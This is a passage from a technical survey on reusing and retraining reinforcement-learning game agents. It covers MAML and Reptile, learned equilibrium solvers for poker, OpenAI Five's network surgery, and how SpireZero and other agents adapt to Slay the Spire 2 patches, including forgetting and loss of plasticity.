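Developers can't reliably predict which transfers will go wrong from how similar the games' rules are. Misère Hex reverses the goal of Hex, yet the 11 × 11 Hex network became far better at it than a network trained from scratch. The 19 × 19 Hex network won only 3% of its games after the same fine-tuning. A developer would therefore have to compare the transferred agent with one trained from scratch during training, and be ready to discard the old weights.

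### MAML and Reptile

Soemers and colleagues trained each network only to play its first game as well as possible. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) instead chooses starting weights by how well the agent performs after brief fine-tuning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*.

MAML has an inner loop and an outer loop. Let θ be the starting weights and Lᵢ(θ) the loss in game i, which in reinforcement learning is minus the expected return. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of θ for each game. With a single step of size α, this gives

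θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where the gradient ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the total loss of the fine-tuned copies:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

Here β is the step size of the outer loop, and its gradient is taken with respect to θ. To compute this gradient, the algorithm has to work out how a small change in θ would have altered the fine-tuned weights. By the chain rule, game i contributes

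(I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′),

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient itself changes from place to place. Computing these effects takes extra work. First-order MAML saves it by leaving out αHᵢ.

Reptile, from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* by Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), is even simpler. It picks a game, trains on it for several steps to get weights θ̃, and then moves the starting weights part of the way there:

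θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

For example, if θ is 2, training on a game moves it to 5 and ε is 0.1, the new starting value is 2.3. Reptile repeats this update with many games. With one training step per game, it is the same as joint training, which minimises the average loss over all games without accounting for later fine-tuning. With more steps, it also moves towards weights from which learning on one batch of data improves results on other data from the same game.

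Nichol and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that has to reproduce a sine wave after seeing ten points on it. The wave's height and position vary between tasks, and the waves average out to zero, so joint training produces a network that always outputs zero. Reptile's starting network also outputs roughly zero, but it learns much faster and closely follows the whole wave after 32 training steps on the ten points.

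### A worked example with two games

Suppose an agent has a single weight θ and may have to play either of two games, with losses

L₁(θ) = ½θ² and L₂(θ) = 2(θ − 1)².

The best weight is 0 for the first game and 1 for the second. Once the game is known, the agent can take one gradient step of size 0.2.

Joint training minimises L₁ + L₂, whose gradient, θ + 4(θ − 1), is zero at θ = 0.8. This starting point is close to the second game's optimum, θ = 1, because an error of the same size adds four times as much loss in that game as in the first.

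MAML takes the step into account. In the first game it leads to 0.8θ, which removes only a fifth of the distance to the best weight. In the second game, where the loss is steeper, the same step removes four-fifths of the distance. The losses after the step are therefore 0.32θ² and 0.08(θ − 1)², and their sum is smallest at θ = 0.2. The other methods fall in between:

| Method | Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
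|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| Reptile with two steps per game | 0.727 | 0.413 | 0.175 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.064 |

MAML starts near the solution of the game that is slow to learn, because one step can correct most of the error in the other game. After that step, its total loss is less than a third of joint training's. Before the step, its loss is more than three times joint training's, so MAML would be the wrong choice for an agent that has to play its first match well.

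The best start also depends on how much fine-tuning will follow. With two steps instead of one, MAML would start at about 0.015, almost exactly at the solution of the first game. With hundreds of steps, the choice would hardly matter, because every start in the table would lead to the right weight in both games. Real networks can get stuck in poor solutions, so their starting weights may matter even in long training runs.

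The benefit can be larger when no single policy works for every game. OpenAI gives the example of image classification tasks whose labels are randomly permuted, where joint training learns very little. The two-button game from the first section has the same structure. Suppose the agent presses button 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and each button is the right one in half of all games. Every value of θ then earns half a point per press on average, so joint training does not favor any of them. But one exact gradient step of size 8 from θ = 0 raises the probability of pressing the right button to 88% in both versions of the game. The same step size from θ = 2 gives 94% in one version and only 24% in the other, averaging 59%. MAML would choose θ = 0, because the agent can still change its policy easily from there.

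### Noisy results and moving opponents

In these examples the agent knows each gradient exactly. In a real game it has to estimate the gradient from matches, whose results vary by chance. Suppose that every gradient estimate in the first example has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A step of size 0.2 turns this into an error of 0.2 in the weight, which raises the expected total loss by

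½ × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.10.

Noise would raise MAML's loss after the step from 0.064 to 0.164, so it would account for more than half of the total. Averaging over ten times as many matches would cut the added loss from 0.1 to 0.01.

MAML training requires many matches for the same reason. For each game in each round of training, the agent plays some matches with the starting weights, takes its inner step, and then plays new matches to evaluate the result. The algorithm can't reuse the first set because, as Finn and colleagues note, their gradient estimate requires data from the current policy. Every additional inner step needs another set of matches.

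Adapting to a new game after training also requires such matches. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* by Ada and Ugur (2024) mentions an earlier MAML-based method for robot control that used 25 trial runs per new task. In a game where the only reward is for winning, a 50% win rate measured over 25 matches has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is too large to detect most improvements. Ada and Ugur's agent needed only one real run because it had learned to predict how the robot moves and could generate the other runs itself. This would be harder in a game with an opponent, because the agent would also have to predict the opponent's actions.

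Even with good estimates, a fine-tuning step can make the agent worse. MAML optimizes for a low loss after fine-tuning, not for improvement over the loss before it. Deleu and Bengio (2018) point out in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that MAML only mildly enforces the condition that fine-tuning should help, if at all. Starting weights can therefore give good results on average even if fine-tuning them makes the agent worse at some games.

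Opponents cause a further difficulty when they learn too. The agent's gradient shows how to improve against the opponent's current strategy, but by the time the agent has taken its step, the opponent may have changed. Suppose the agent chooses a number x and receives xy points from an opponent who chooses y. The agent wants a high score and the opponent a low one, and at the equilibrium both numbers are 0. If each side follows its own gradient with steps of 0.2, the updates are

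x ← x + 0.2y and y ← y − 0.2x.

Each pair of updates multiplies x² + y² by 1.04. Players that start anywhere but the equilibrium circle around it and drift outwards, and after about 35 pairs they are twice as far away. They never settle, even though both have exact gradients. Changing the starting weights can't fix this unless the new weights are exactly at the equilibrium.

### Solvers that learn from similar games

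Methods that compute equilibria avoid this circling by tracking regret. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action instead of following its actual strategy. Regret matching, a standard method, chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far and ignores actions with negative totals.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A player starts by choosing all three moves equally often, and the opponent chooses rock. The player averages 0 points, while paper would have scored 1 and scissors −1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are (0, 1, −1). The player switches entirely to paper, and the opponent responds with scissors. This adds regrets of (2, 0, 1), for totals of (2, 1, 0). In the third round, the player chooses rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

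In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium over time, even though their strategies in each round may keep changing. A solver runs this process with simulated players. Poker programs use it before play and also during play, as part of a search. Poker involves many similar situations with different cards and amounts of money, so a solver could learn from earlier ones to find the next equilibrium faster.

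Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning in Games*, did this by learning the strategy from which the solver starts. In one version, it starts each new game from the average of the equilibria of earlier ones. The average number of steps it needs to get within roughly ε of an equilibrium is then at most

2V²/ε² + 8(1 + log T)D²/(Tε²).

T is the number of games, D measures the size of the space of possible strategies, and V² is the variance of the equilibria. The second term comes from having to learn a good start, and it shrinks as the number of games grows. The first term depends on how similar the games are. If all equilibria lie in a region one-tenth as wide as the whole space, the limit eventually falls by a factor of at least 100. If the games have nothing in common, the limit is about as high as when each game is solved separately.

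Harris and colleagues took two endgames from the match between the poker program Libratus and top professionals, and made 200 versions of each by changing how much money the players had. With the same 1,000 steps per version, a learned start led to results up to ten times closer to equilibrium than the usual start. Starting from the last solution worked best when the amounts rose gradually, but an average over earlier games worked better when they jumped around. The comparison used only one gradient-based solver, so it doesn't show whether learned starts would beat the regret-matching methods common in poker. The theory also assumes that players have the same possible strategies in every game, so it doesn't cover a patch that adds a new action.

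Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues (2023), in *Learning not to Regret*, left the start alone and trained a network to predict the next regrets. The solver adds the prediction p to the total regrets R before it chooses a strategy:

σ ∝ max(R + p, 0).

In the example above, a prediction of (2, 0, 1) after the first round would have led the player to choose rock two-thirds of the time one round earlier. The player would have averaged a third of a point against scissors instead of losing a full point.

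The network trains on many games from the same family to minimize the total regret after 64 steps. In a new game, good predictions help the solver approach an equilibrium faster. Wrong predictions can slow it down, but as long as they stay within fixed limits, the total regret after T steps grows no faster than √T. The average regret per step therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and the solver still approaches an equilibrium.

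Sychrovský and colleagues also trained a network that chooses the strategy directly, which has no such guarantee. They tested both on the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with random public cards and random beliefs about the players' hands. The table shows the average number of steps each method needed to reach a given exploitability, in units of a player's initial stake.

| Exploitability | Regret matching | Predicted regrets | Direct strategy |
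|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.06 | 212 | 26 | 41 |
| 0.02 | 615 | 118 | 157 |

With predicted regrets, the solver was 5 to 20 times faster than regret matching. A standard predictor that repeats the last regret didn't help and needed 793 steps to reach 0.02. On a single processor thread, the learned predictor achieved in one minute what took regret matching about 26 minutes. Training it took two days, which the 25 minutes saved per game would make up for after about 115 games.

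The guarantee proved useful outside the training games. The researchers trained both networks on variations of rock-paper-scissors and then tested them on games with random payoffs. The network that chose strategies directly did much worse on these games, while the solver with predicted regrets kept improving and beat regret matching. But the guarantee covers only eventual convergence. In the poker tests, the predictor's performance changed abruptly when the researchers calculated payoffs more or less precisely than in training.

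In these tests, the network guided only the decisions at the start of the betting round, and another solver handled the rest. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) extends the approach to self-play. Its network processes the regrets at each decision point separately and predicts how the next regret will differ from the last.

### What researchers can prove for potential games

These solvers calculate strategies for games with known rules and manageable size. For agents that learn by gradient steps, the strongest results concern potential games, where a single function Φ captures every player's incentives. If any one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs, that player's return changes by exactly as much as Φ:

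Jᵢ(new θᵢ, others) − Jᵢ(old θᵢ, others) = Φ(new θᵢ, others) − Φ(old θᵢ, others).

Here Jᵢ is player i's expected return and θᵢ is its weights. A simple example is a team whose members all receive the same reward, with that reward as Φ. When every player follows its own gradient, together they follow the gradient of Φ, so their weights don't cycle.

Most competitive games have no potential. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In every outcome, the loser can gain 2 points by turning its coin over. Four such changes in a row lead back to the original outcome, but Φ would have risen by 8. Φ can have only one value for each outcome, so matching pennies has no potential.

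Harris and colleagues proved that, in a series of potential games, starting each game from the last solution reduces the average number of steps when the potential function Φ changes little between games. If Φ changes by at most δ each time, the average number of steps needed to get within ε of an equilibrium is, after many games, at most proportional to δ/ε². The players can use ordinary gradient steps and don't need to know when one game ends and the next begins.

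Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) studied MAML itself with several learning agents in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*. They defined a meta-Nash equilibrium as a set of starting weights, one for each agent, where no agent could raise its average return after fine-tuning by changing only its own starting weights. They proved that, under two conditions, these equilibria are exactly the points where no agent can improve by following its gradient. First, the return after fine-tuning must vary smoothly with the weights, which must lie in a bounded, convex region. Second, when an agent can't improve by following its gradient, there must be no better starting weights for it further away, which is a strong assumption for neural networks.

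This part applies to general games, but it only describes points where learning could stop and doesn't show that learning will reach them. For potential games, Yan and colleagues proved that choosing the starting weights is itself a potential game, and that the starting weights with the highest average potential Φ after fine-tuning are a meta-Nash equilibrium. The proof requires each agent's fine-tuning to be independent of the other agents' policies. Yan and colleagues used MAML, in which each agent's gradient depends on what the others do, so the proof doesn't cover their algorithm.

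They tested that algorithm on a simulated highway where one car has to merge into a lane with eight others. The tasks differed in how strongly the other drivers prioritised keeping their speed. In three examples, the cars came close to the best policy for the task within about ten gradient steps. In 5,000 further runs, the merging car had no collisions, compared with six when fine-tuning started from a policy trained on one different task. That policy's training was far less varied, so the advantage may come from training on many tasks rather than from how MAML chooses the starting weights. A policy trained jointly on the same range of tasks would have been a more informative comparison.

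## Continuing to train an agent after a patch

When a studio patches a game, the obvious starting point for training on the new version is the weights of the agent that already plays the old one. Most of the game usually stays the same, so the agent may need only a few corrections. But the patch may add content that the network has no inputs or outputs for. Further training can also damage skills the agent still needs, and a network that has trained for a long time may be slow to learn anything new.

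### Surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five trained for ten months while both Dota 2 and OpenAI's own code kept changing. Training a new agent after every change would have taken far too long, so Berner and colleagues developed a set of techniques they called surgery. They built a new network of the required shape that gave the same outputs as the old one in the same game situation, then continued training it. Where an exact match was impossible, they made the outputs nearly the same. They did this over twenty times, about once every two weeks.

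Suppose a layer computes y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ and needs a third input, x₃, for the number of charges on a new item. Surgery gives the new input a weight of zero:

y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0x₃.

If the inputs are 4, 5 and 3, the old layer and the new layer with its zero weight both output 1. If that weight were random, such as 0.7, the new layer would output 3.1, and the error would spread through the rest of the network. Training can still change the zero weight, because its input x₃ becomes nonzero as soon as the item appears in a match.

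Adding a unit inside the network takes more care. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If all the weights were zero, none would ever change, because the gradients of the outgoing weights depend on the unit's output, which would be zero, and the gradients of the incoming weights depend on the outgoing weights. This combination of random and zero weights does not work for the network's memory, because its units feed back into one another. When OpenAI doubled the memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, it used small random weights, as large as it could make them without noticeably lowering the agent's rating.

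Surgery preserves the network's behaviour, which may be wrong under new rules. OpenAI Five generally played well enough on a new version of Dota 2 to adapt smoothly. Where possible, the researchers still introduced changes gradually, raising the share of training matches that included them from 0% to 100%. A sudden change had caused trouble with buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero at once. When the network took over buyback decisions from a script, it made them badly at first, and the agent started adapting its whole strategy to matches in which both sides misused buyback.

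After each surgery, the researchers kept the learning rate at zero for several hours so that the training algorithm could update its running averages of the gradients before changing the network. They also performed the same surgery on the stored older versions that served as opponents. Removing an input would have changed the network's outputs, so they kept obsolete inputs and set them to constant values.

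### The rerun from scratch

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final game version, network design and code throughout. After two months, Rerun won over 98% of its matches against the final version of OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped the run.

OpenAI measured the computation used for training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations per second for a day. OpenAI Five had used about 770 by the time it beat OG and 820 by the end of training, while Rerun used about 150. These figures cover only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the money spent on training.

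Surgery may still have been the right choice while the game and the code were changing. If OpenAI had restarted training after each of the twenty major changes, and each restart had needed as much time and computing power as Rerun, the total would have been 40 months and 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Rerun also benefited from code and training settings that OpenAI had worked out during the long run. But once the game and the code had settled, a fresh start produced a much stronger agent with less than a fifth of the computing power used in the long run.

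Berner and colleagues did not establish why the older agent had levelled off at a lower strength. It had trained for months under older rules, started with a smaller network, and gone through many experiments with its training settings. Long training may also have reduced its ability to learn.

### Two patches in Slay the Spire 2

OpenAI changed the game, the network and the training settings so often that its results cannot show the effect of any single rule change on the agent. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) measured these effects with SpireZero, an agent for the single-player card game Slay the Spire 2. The player picks a character, fights through about 50 floors of monsters while adding cards to a deck, and has to beat two final bosses in a row to win.

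SpireZero has a separate network for each character. Each network trained with PPO on 1.7 to 7.1 billion decisions from its own games, without human examples or search. At the highest difficulty, SpireZero wins 73% of games on average with the five original characters. The same networks win 60% on an older version of the game, where the best language model won 35%.

The researchers ran the game's own code, in which a number called the seed determines the random events, so they could play the same games before and after a patch. They also compared the code of successive versions and wrote switches that restored the old form of individual cards, items and rules.

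New content did not require changes to the structure of SpireZero's network. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each name to one of 65,536 rows in a table, and each row holds an embedding of 256 numbers. A new card's name therefore already has a row, though the network still has to learn what the name means. With 2,500 names in use, a new name would have about a 4% chance of sharing a row with an existing one.

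A changed card keeps its old row, which, like a changed hero's identity label, does not reveal the change. The two patches had very different effects:

| | Version 0.113 | Version 0.114 |
|---|---|---|
| Character hit hardest | Ironclad | Fool |
| Immediate loss in win rate | 10 points | 34 points, from 55% to 21% |
| Main cause | One card | 40 rebalanced cards |
| Recovery | Full, in three to five hours | 10 points after 300 million decisions |

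Version 0.113 changed 57 cards, 69 relics (items with lasting effects) and 35 monsters. It arrived midway through training, when the agents were winning about 40% to 60% of their games. The agents whose decks had relied most on weakened cards lost the most.

For the Ironclad, almost the whole loss came from a change to one card, Forgotten Ritual. Before the patch, it always gave the player energy, which is needed to play other cards. After the patch, it gave energy only if the player had exhausted another card (removed it for the rest of the fight) that turn. Restoring the old rule brought back all 10 points. The other 77 changes that the researchers could reverse made little difference, even together.

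Wang and colleagues also built 12 artificial patches, each from a random half of the changes in the real one. Adding up the effects of the individual changes predicted the results of these patches with a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence that effects add up than the high correlation suggests, because the results depended mostly on whether a patch included the change to Forgotten Ritual. The second patch is a better test because its loss came from many cards, and the effects of random halves still added up to nearly all of it.

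Before running any games on version 0.114, the researchers read the list of changes and recorded a prediction that the Fool would get worse and the other five characters would not. The other five changed by less than one point on average. Knowing which cards each agent relies on can therefore be enough to tell which agents need retraining.

The Ironclad recovered with about 3% of the experience it had needed to train from scratch, while the Fool improved no faster than when it first learned the game. The contrast is less extreme in hours. The Fool regained its first 10 points in 300 million decisions, which take between 11 and 29 hours at SpireZero's training speeds, with 24 still to regain. The patches also affected different characters and caused losses of different sizes, so we can't attribute the whole difference in recovery to the number of changed cards.

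### AlphaDefect on the same game

*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) describes another PPO agent for Slay the Spire 2, with more built-in help. Its network receives a table of each card's attributes and the game engine's calculations of what an action will do, such as a card's damage after all modifiers. In training, its value estimate also uses information hidden from the player. During play, the agent can search ahead in difficult fights.

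SpireZero played the same games for which AlphaDefect had published results without search. It did about six percentage points better with two characters and about equally well with two others. An agent therefore doesn't need the extra inputs to reach this level, but the comparison doesn't show which design learns faster, because the agents trained on different numbers of decisions.

AlphaDefect's network for one character, the Defect, played version 0.113 about as well as an earlier version without retraining. Its developers added the new names and attributes to its inputs, and it won 76.9% of 1,000 games, compared with 76.7% of 1,500 different games on the earlier version. The attribute table may have helped with new cards, as shared attributes can with new heroes, but Chen, Yu and Komiyama did not test a network without the table. In SpireZero's results, how much this patch hurt an agent's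 play depended heavily on which cards it used, which may also explain AlphaDefect's result.

To test how much the network relied on the identities of cards, relics and enemies, they hid these from a partly trained Ironclad network and continued its training for 140 million decisions. It won none of its 1,000 test games, while an otherwise identical network won 57.3%.

### Why abandoned cards come back slowly

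SpireZero recovered from the first patch by giving up the card Forgotten Ritual. Before the patch, it had taken the card three out of every four times it could. This rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. Wang and colleagues then restored the original rule, but before any further training, the agent turned down the card all 156 times it was offered.

Even with training, the agent did not use the card for about 200 million decisions. It took 400 to 500 million decisions to get back to about half its former rate of use, more than ten times as long as the initial halving had taken. The recovery started from rare fights in which the game itself put a copy of the card into the agent's hand.

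A simplified calculation shows why recovery can be so slow. Suppose the agent takes an offered card with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training adjusts, and taking the card changes the expected return by Δ. The gradient with respect to z is then

p(1 − p)Δ.

An agent trained by policy gradient can be much slower to resume using a card after a patch restores it than it was to drop the card when an earlier patch weakened it. Suppose the agent uses the card with probability p and otherwise takes one alternative action, and the two differ in expected return by Δ. The expected gradient on the card's logit then has size p(1 − p)Δ. This is 0.19Δ at p = 0.75 but only 0.0099Δ at p = 0.01, because the agent rarely uses the card and so learns little about its effect. If the restored card helps as much as the weakened one hurt, the climb from 1% to 37.5% takes about 15 times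 as long as the fall from 75% to 37.5%. If the agent starts at 0.1%, the climb takes about 145 times as long as that fall.

This also affects cards that a patch improves. Version 0.114 strengthened 12 of the Fool's cards that the agent had almost never taken. After 300 million decisions, it still ignored eight of them.

Cards that work only in combination are even harder to learn. After the patch, Forgotten Ritual needed a partner that exhausts cards, and the agent learned only part of this pairing. When the researchers made the enabling play for it, it often followed up with Forgotten Ritual, but it seldom made the enabling play itself. AlphaDefect behaved the same way. Both agents also underuse many of the combination cards that strong human players use. Because the two agents have different designs, this weakness probably comes from how they learn rather than from one particular network.

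Forced practice can help an agent adapt. Wang and colleagues made one agent take every card from the exhaust family it was offered in half of its training games, but did not train it to imitate those forced choices. In its other games, the agent started to choose these cards by itself. It first adopted Stoke, which works alone, then Feel No Pain, which needs Stoke, and finally Dark Embrace, which needs both. After a patch, a developer could similarly force some practice with every option that the patch notes list as strengthened.

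### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. It happens because the same weights affect play in many situations, so an update that improves play in one situation can worsen it in others. SpireZero largely avoided this. After its Ironclad agent adapted to version 0.113, it still played the old version as well as an agent trained only on that version, even though it no longer took Forgotten Ritual.

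Agents in other games have forgotten much more. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues started with a network that had learned the dungeon game NetHack by imitating a rule-based program. The network scored over 5,000 points but rarely got past the first level, so further reinforcement learning took place mostly on that level. The network lost skills it needed deeper in the dungeon, and its score fell and did not recover.

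A patch could cause the same problem in any long game. If it makes the opening harder, the agent may lose most matches early and get little practice in later stages. By the time it has learned the new opening, it may have forgotten how to finish a match.

One remedy is to keep distilling the old policy into the new one during training. This adds a penalty to the loss,

λ E[KL(π_old(s) ‖ π(s))],

which grows as the new policy π moves away from the old one in the states s that the average covers. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues used states that the agent was currently visiting, and its score rose to over 10,000. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their old network had trained only from the seventh room onwards and gave poor guidance in earlier rooms. There the method worked only with stored states from the later rooms.

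After a patch, such a penalty can also preserve bad habits. For example, it would push the new Ironclad network to keep taking Forgotten Ritual because the old one did. A developer could exclude states that involve changed content from the penalty or gradually reduce λ.

Another remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old experience into the new training data. The game publisher EA used it for a goalkeeper in the football game EA Sports FC 25, as Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*. The agent trained with SAC, an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. When testers found a situation the agent handled badly, the researchers trained on that situation, taking half of each batch from the old buffer and half from new play. Each round started with new, randomly initialized networks, so only the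 experience carried over.

They corrected three especially difficult situations one after another. The table gives success rates after each round.

| Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training situations | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Situation 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Situation 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Situation 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

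Rehearsal protected the general skills well, but each round undid some of the earlier corrections. Round 1 also wiped out what little success the agent had in situation 2, which nobody would have noticed without a separate test.

Storing old experience also helped outside games. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on a series of parking tasks. PPO, which learns only from recent experience, quickly lost its skill at perpendicular parking after moving on to diagonal parking. SAC kept its skill as long as its replay buffer held enough experience from the earlier task.

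These results make it harder to explain why SpireZero, which also uses PPO, forgot so little. It may have kept its old skills partly because the patch left most of the game unchanged, so it continued to practise most of them. Learning from its own current play may also have helped. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites a finding that, at equal performance on the new task, online reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network on fixed examples of correct answers. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting with several reinforcement learning methods in models that process images and text, so reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent forgetting.

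### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because an agent that has only forgotten a game can relearn it as quickly as a new network can learn it.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent called Rainbow cycle through several Atari games, with 20 million frames of practice per visit. In most of the games, it learned more slowly on each return and ended up with a lower score than after its first visit, and lower than a new network would have reached. In some, it eventually stopped improving.

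Smaller changes were less consistently harmful. When the agent cycled through the modes of a single game, its performance got worse in Breakout, especially in modes that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, it recovered faster on later visits to a mode and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it continued to do well in all modes but one. A series of patches therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a network's performance, but it is hard to predict which changes will.

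Units that stop responding are part of the explanation. Many networks use units that output max(x, 0), where x is a weighted sum of their inputs. If x is negative in every state, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In Rainbow, fewer units stayed active with each visit, and the gradients shrank even though the agent's errors remained large. Abbas and colleagues reduced the problem by using units that output both max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), so one output is active whenever x isn't zero.

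Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods that learn from their current play, such as PPO, also lose plasticity, including in Montezuma's Revenge and Procgen. Several remedies from other kinds of training failed, and some did worse than no remedy. Methods they call regenerative consistently helped.

An early version of SpireZero also showed these symptoms. Nearly half of its units were almost inactive, the overall size of its weights had doubled, and it was much worse than an untrained network at learning new random targets. Wang and colleagues distilled its behaviour into a new network and then trained with much smaller steps. None of the six resulting networks had these problems after billions of decisions of training. When version 0.113 arrived, a network with 3.5 billion decisions of training adapted as quickly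 as a fresh distilled copy of itself.

### Why small steps help

SpireZero automatically adjusts its learning rate so that each update changes the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.0005, roughly a twentieth of the usual amount. If two actions are equally likely, an update of that size moves the probability of one from 50% to about 51.6%, compared with about 57% for an update of the usual size.

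Smaller steps help because gradient estimates are noisy, especially when a strong agent wins or loses mainly because of the cards it draws. To measure this noise, Wang and colleagues compared the gradients from two independent batches of N decisions. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, the batch size at which the useful signal equals the noise is

N₁ = N(1 − c)/c.

SpireZero uses 131,072 decisions per batch. If c were 0.01, reaching that point would take about 13 million decisions, or 99 batches. For a skilled SpireZero agent, the two gradients were almost unrelated.

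With small steps, errors from many batches partly cancel out. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each a twentieth as long as one large step. The useful parts add up to the same distance, but independent random errors add up to only 1/√20, or 22%, of the error in the large step. The small steps require 20 batches of experience instead of one.

The researchers took an Ironclad agent that won 73% of its games and trained copies of it for another 40 million decisions with different step sizes. The usual small steps preserved the win rate, while step sizes typical for PPO reduced it to between 5% and 11%. Larger steps also slowed recovery from version 0.113.

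Beukman and colleagues similarly found that PPO agents in simulated robot tasks kept changing their policies without improving when the update steps were too large for the amount of noise. When they reduced the step size, an agent that had levelled off immediately started to improve again. The extra parallel games in their Kinetix experiment helped partly by making each update less noisy.

It is less certain that small steps also prevented the loss of plasticity in SpireZero, because the early network learned from random weights while the later ones started with a distilled policy that already played well. To tell whether the small steps or the distilled policy prevented the loss, one would have to train the distilled network with large steps for billions of decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that overly large steps may also help explain why Rerun overtook OpenAI Five, but OpenAI did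 not test this.

### From single-player to competitive games

The effects of a patch are much easier to measure in Slay the Spire 2 because the game has no opponent that learns. If SpireZero plays badly under the new rules, its win rate falls. In a symmetric two-player game, an agent that plays itself wins half the time before and after a patch, however badly it plays. Developers therefore need a fixed set of opponents to test the agent against, and the patch may weaken those opponents too.

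In a competitive game, the direct effect of a rule change can also be a poor guide to the best response. If a patch to rock-paper-scissors doubled the points that rock wins from scissors, the equilibrium would shift from a third of each move to a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Players should choose rock less often, even though it is stronger, because their opponents will play paper more often. SpireZero's experiments, which replay the same games with one change reversed, would not capture such reactions unless the opponents also retrained.

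Forgetting may also do more harm when opponents can bring back an old strategy. In self-play, an agent stops practising its defence against a tactic once both sides stop using it. OpenAI Five played 20% of its training matches against older versions of itself, which gives some protection as long as those versions still use the tactic.

Slow rediscovery may be less of a problem when the training program chooses the characters. OpenAI Five practised with random lineups and partly random items, so it had to keep playing heroes even when they were weak. It could still abandon a tactic or a combination of abilities. The arguments about noisy gradients and inactive units do not depend on the game having a single player, but SpireZero's results can't show how well small steps keep up with an opponent whose strategy is changing.

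### What studios need

For a commercial game, retraining also has to fit the studio's schedule. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes EA's requirements. A game in development can change every day, so the goalkeeper agent had to finish a full training run overnight. If players of a released game find an easy way to score against it, the studio needs a correction within about four hours. Correcting the agent with rehearsal took two to four hours.

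EA's goalkeeper had to train in the real game alongside other systems, so it could collect only about 120 decisions per second, compared with 3,000 to 8,000 for SpireZero. At EA's speed, the 300 million decisions that recovered less than a third of the Fool's loss would take almost 29 days. Slow collection is one reason EA's researchers chose SAC, which learns more from each decision than PPO. For soldiers' movement in the shooter Battlefield 6, they could run 240 agents at once, and PPO finished training in about two hours.

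A faster simulator can help, but only if it matches the current version of the game. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) reports that community-made simulators of Balatro, another card game, had fallen behind its patches, so strategies learned in them failed in the current game. SpireZero avoided this problem by running its game's own code.

The agent also has to be small enough to run quickly. In EA Sports FC 25, reading the game state and choosing an action could take at most 200 microseconds, even on the weakest supported machines. The goalkeeper's network had about 300,000 weights and ran 30 microseconds under this limit.

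Studios usually want believable characters whose behaviour designers can control, rather than the strongest possible opponent. EA's network therefore controls only the goalkeeper's positioning, while hand-written code handles saves and other actions. This division also limits the damage from retraining, since the studio replaces only one small policy. EA checks that policy with 344 tests and adds a new one whenever testers find another problem.

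## Planning with a model of the new game

SpireZero had to relearn the changed cards after each patch because its knowledge of them was stored in its weights. An agent that plans can get some of this knowledge from a simulator instead. If the simulator contains the new rule or lineup, the agent can work out the consequences during the match, without further training.

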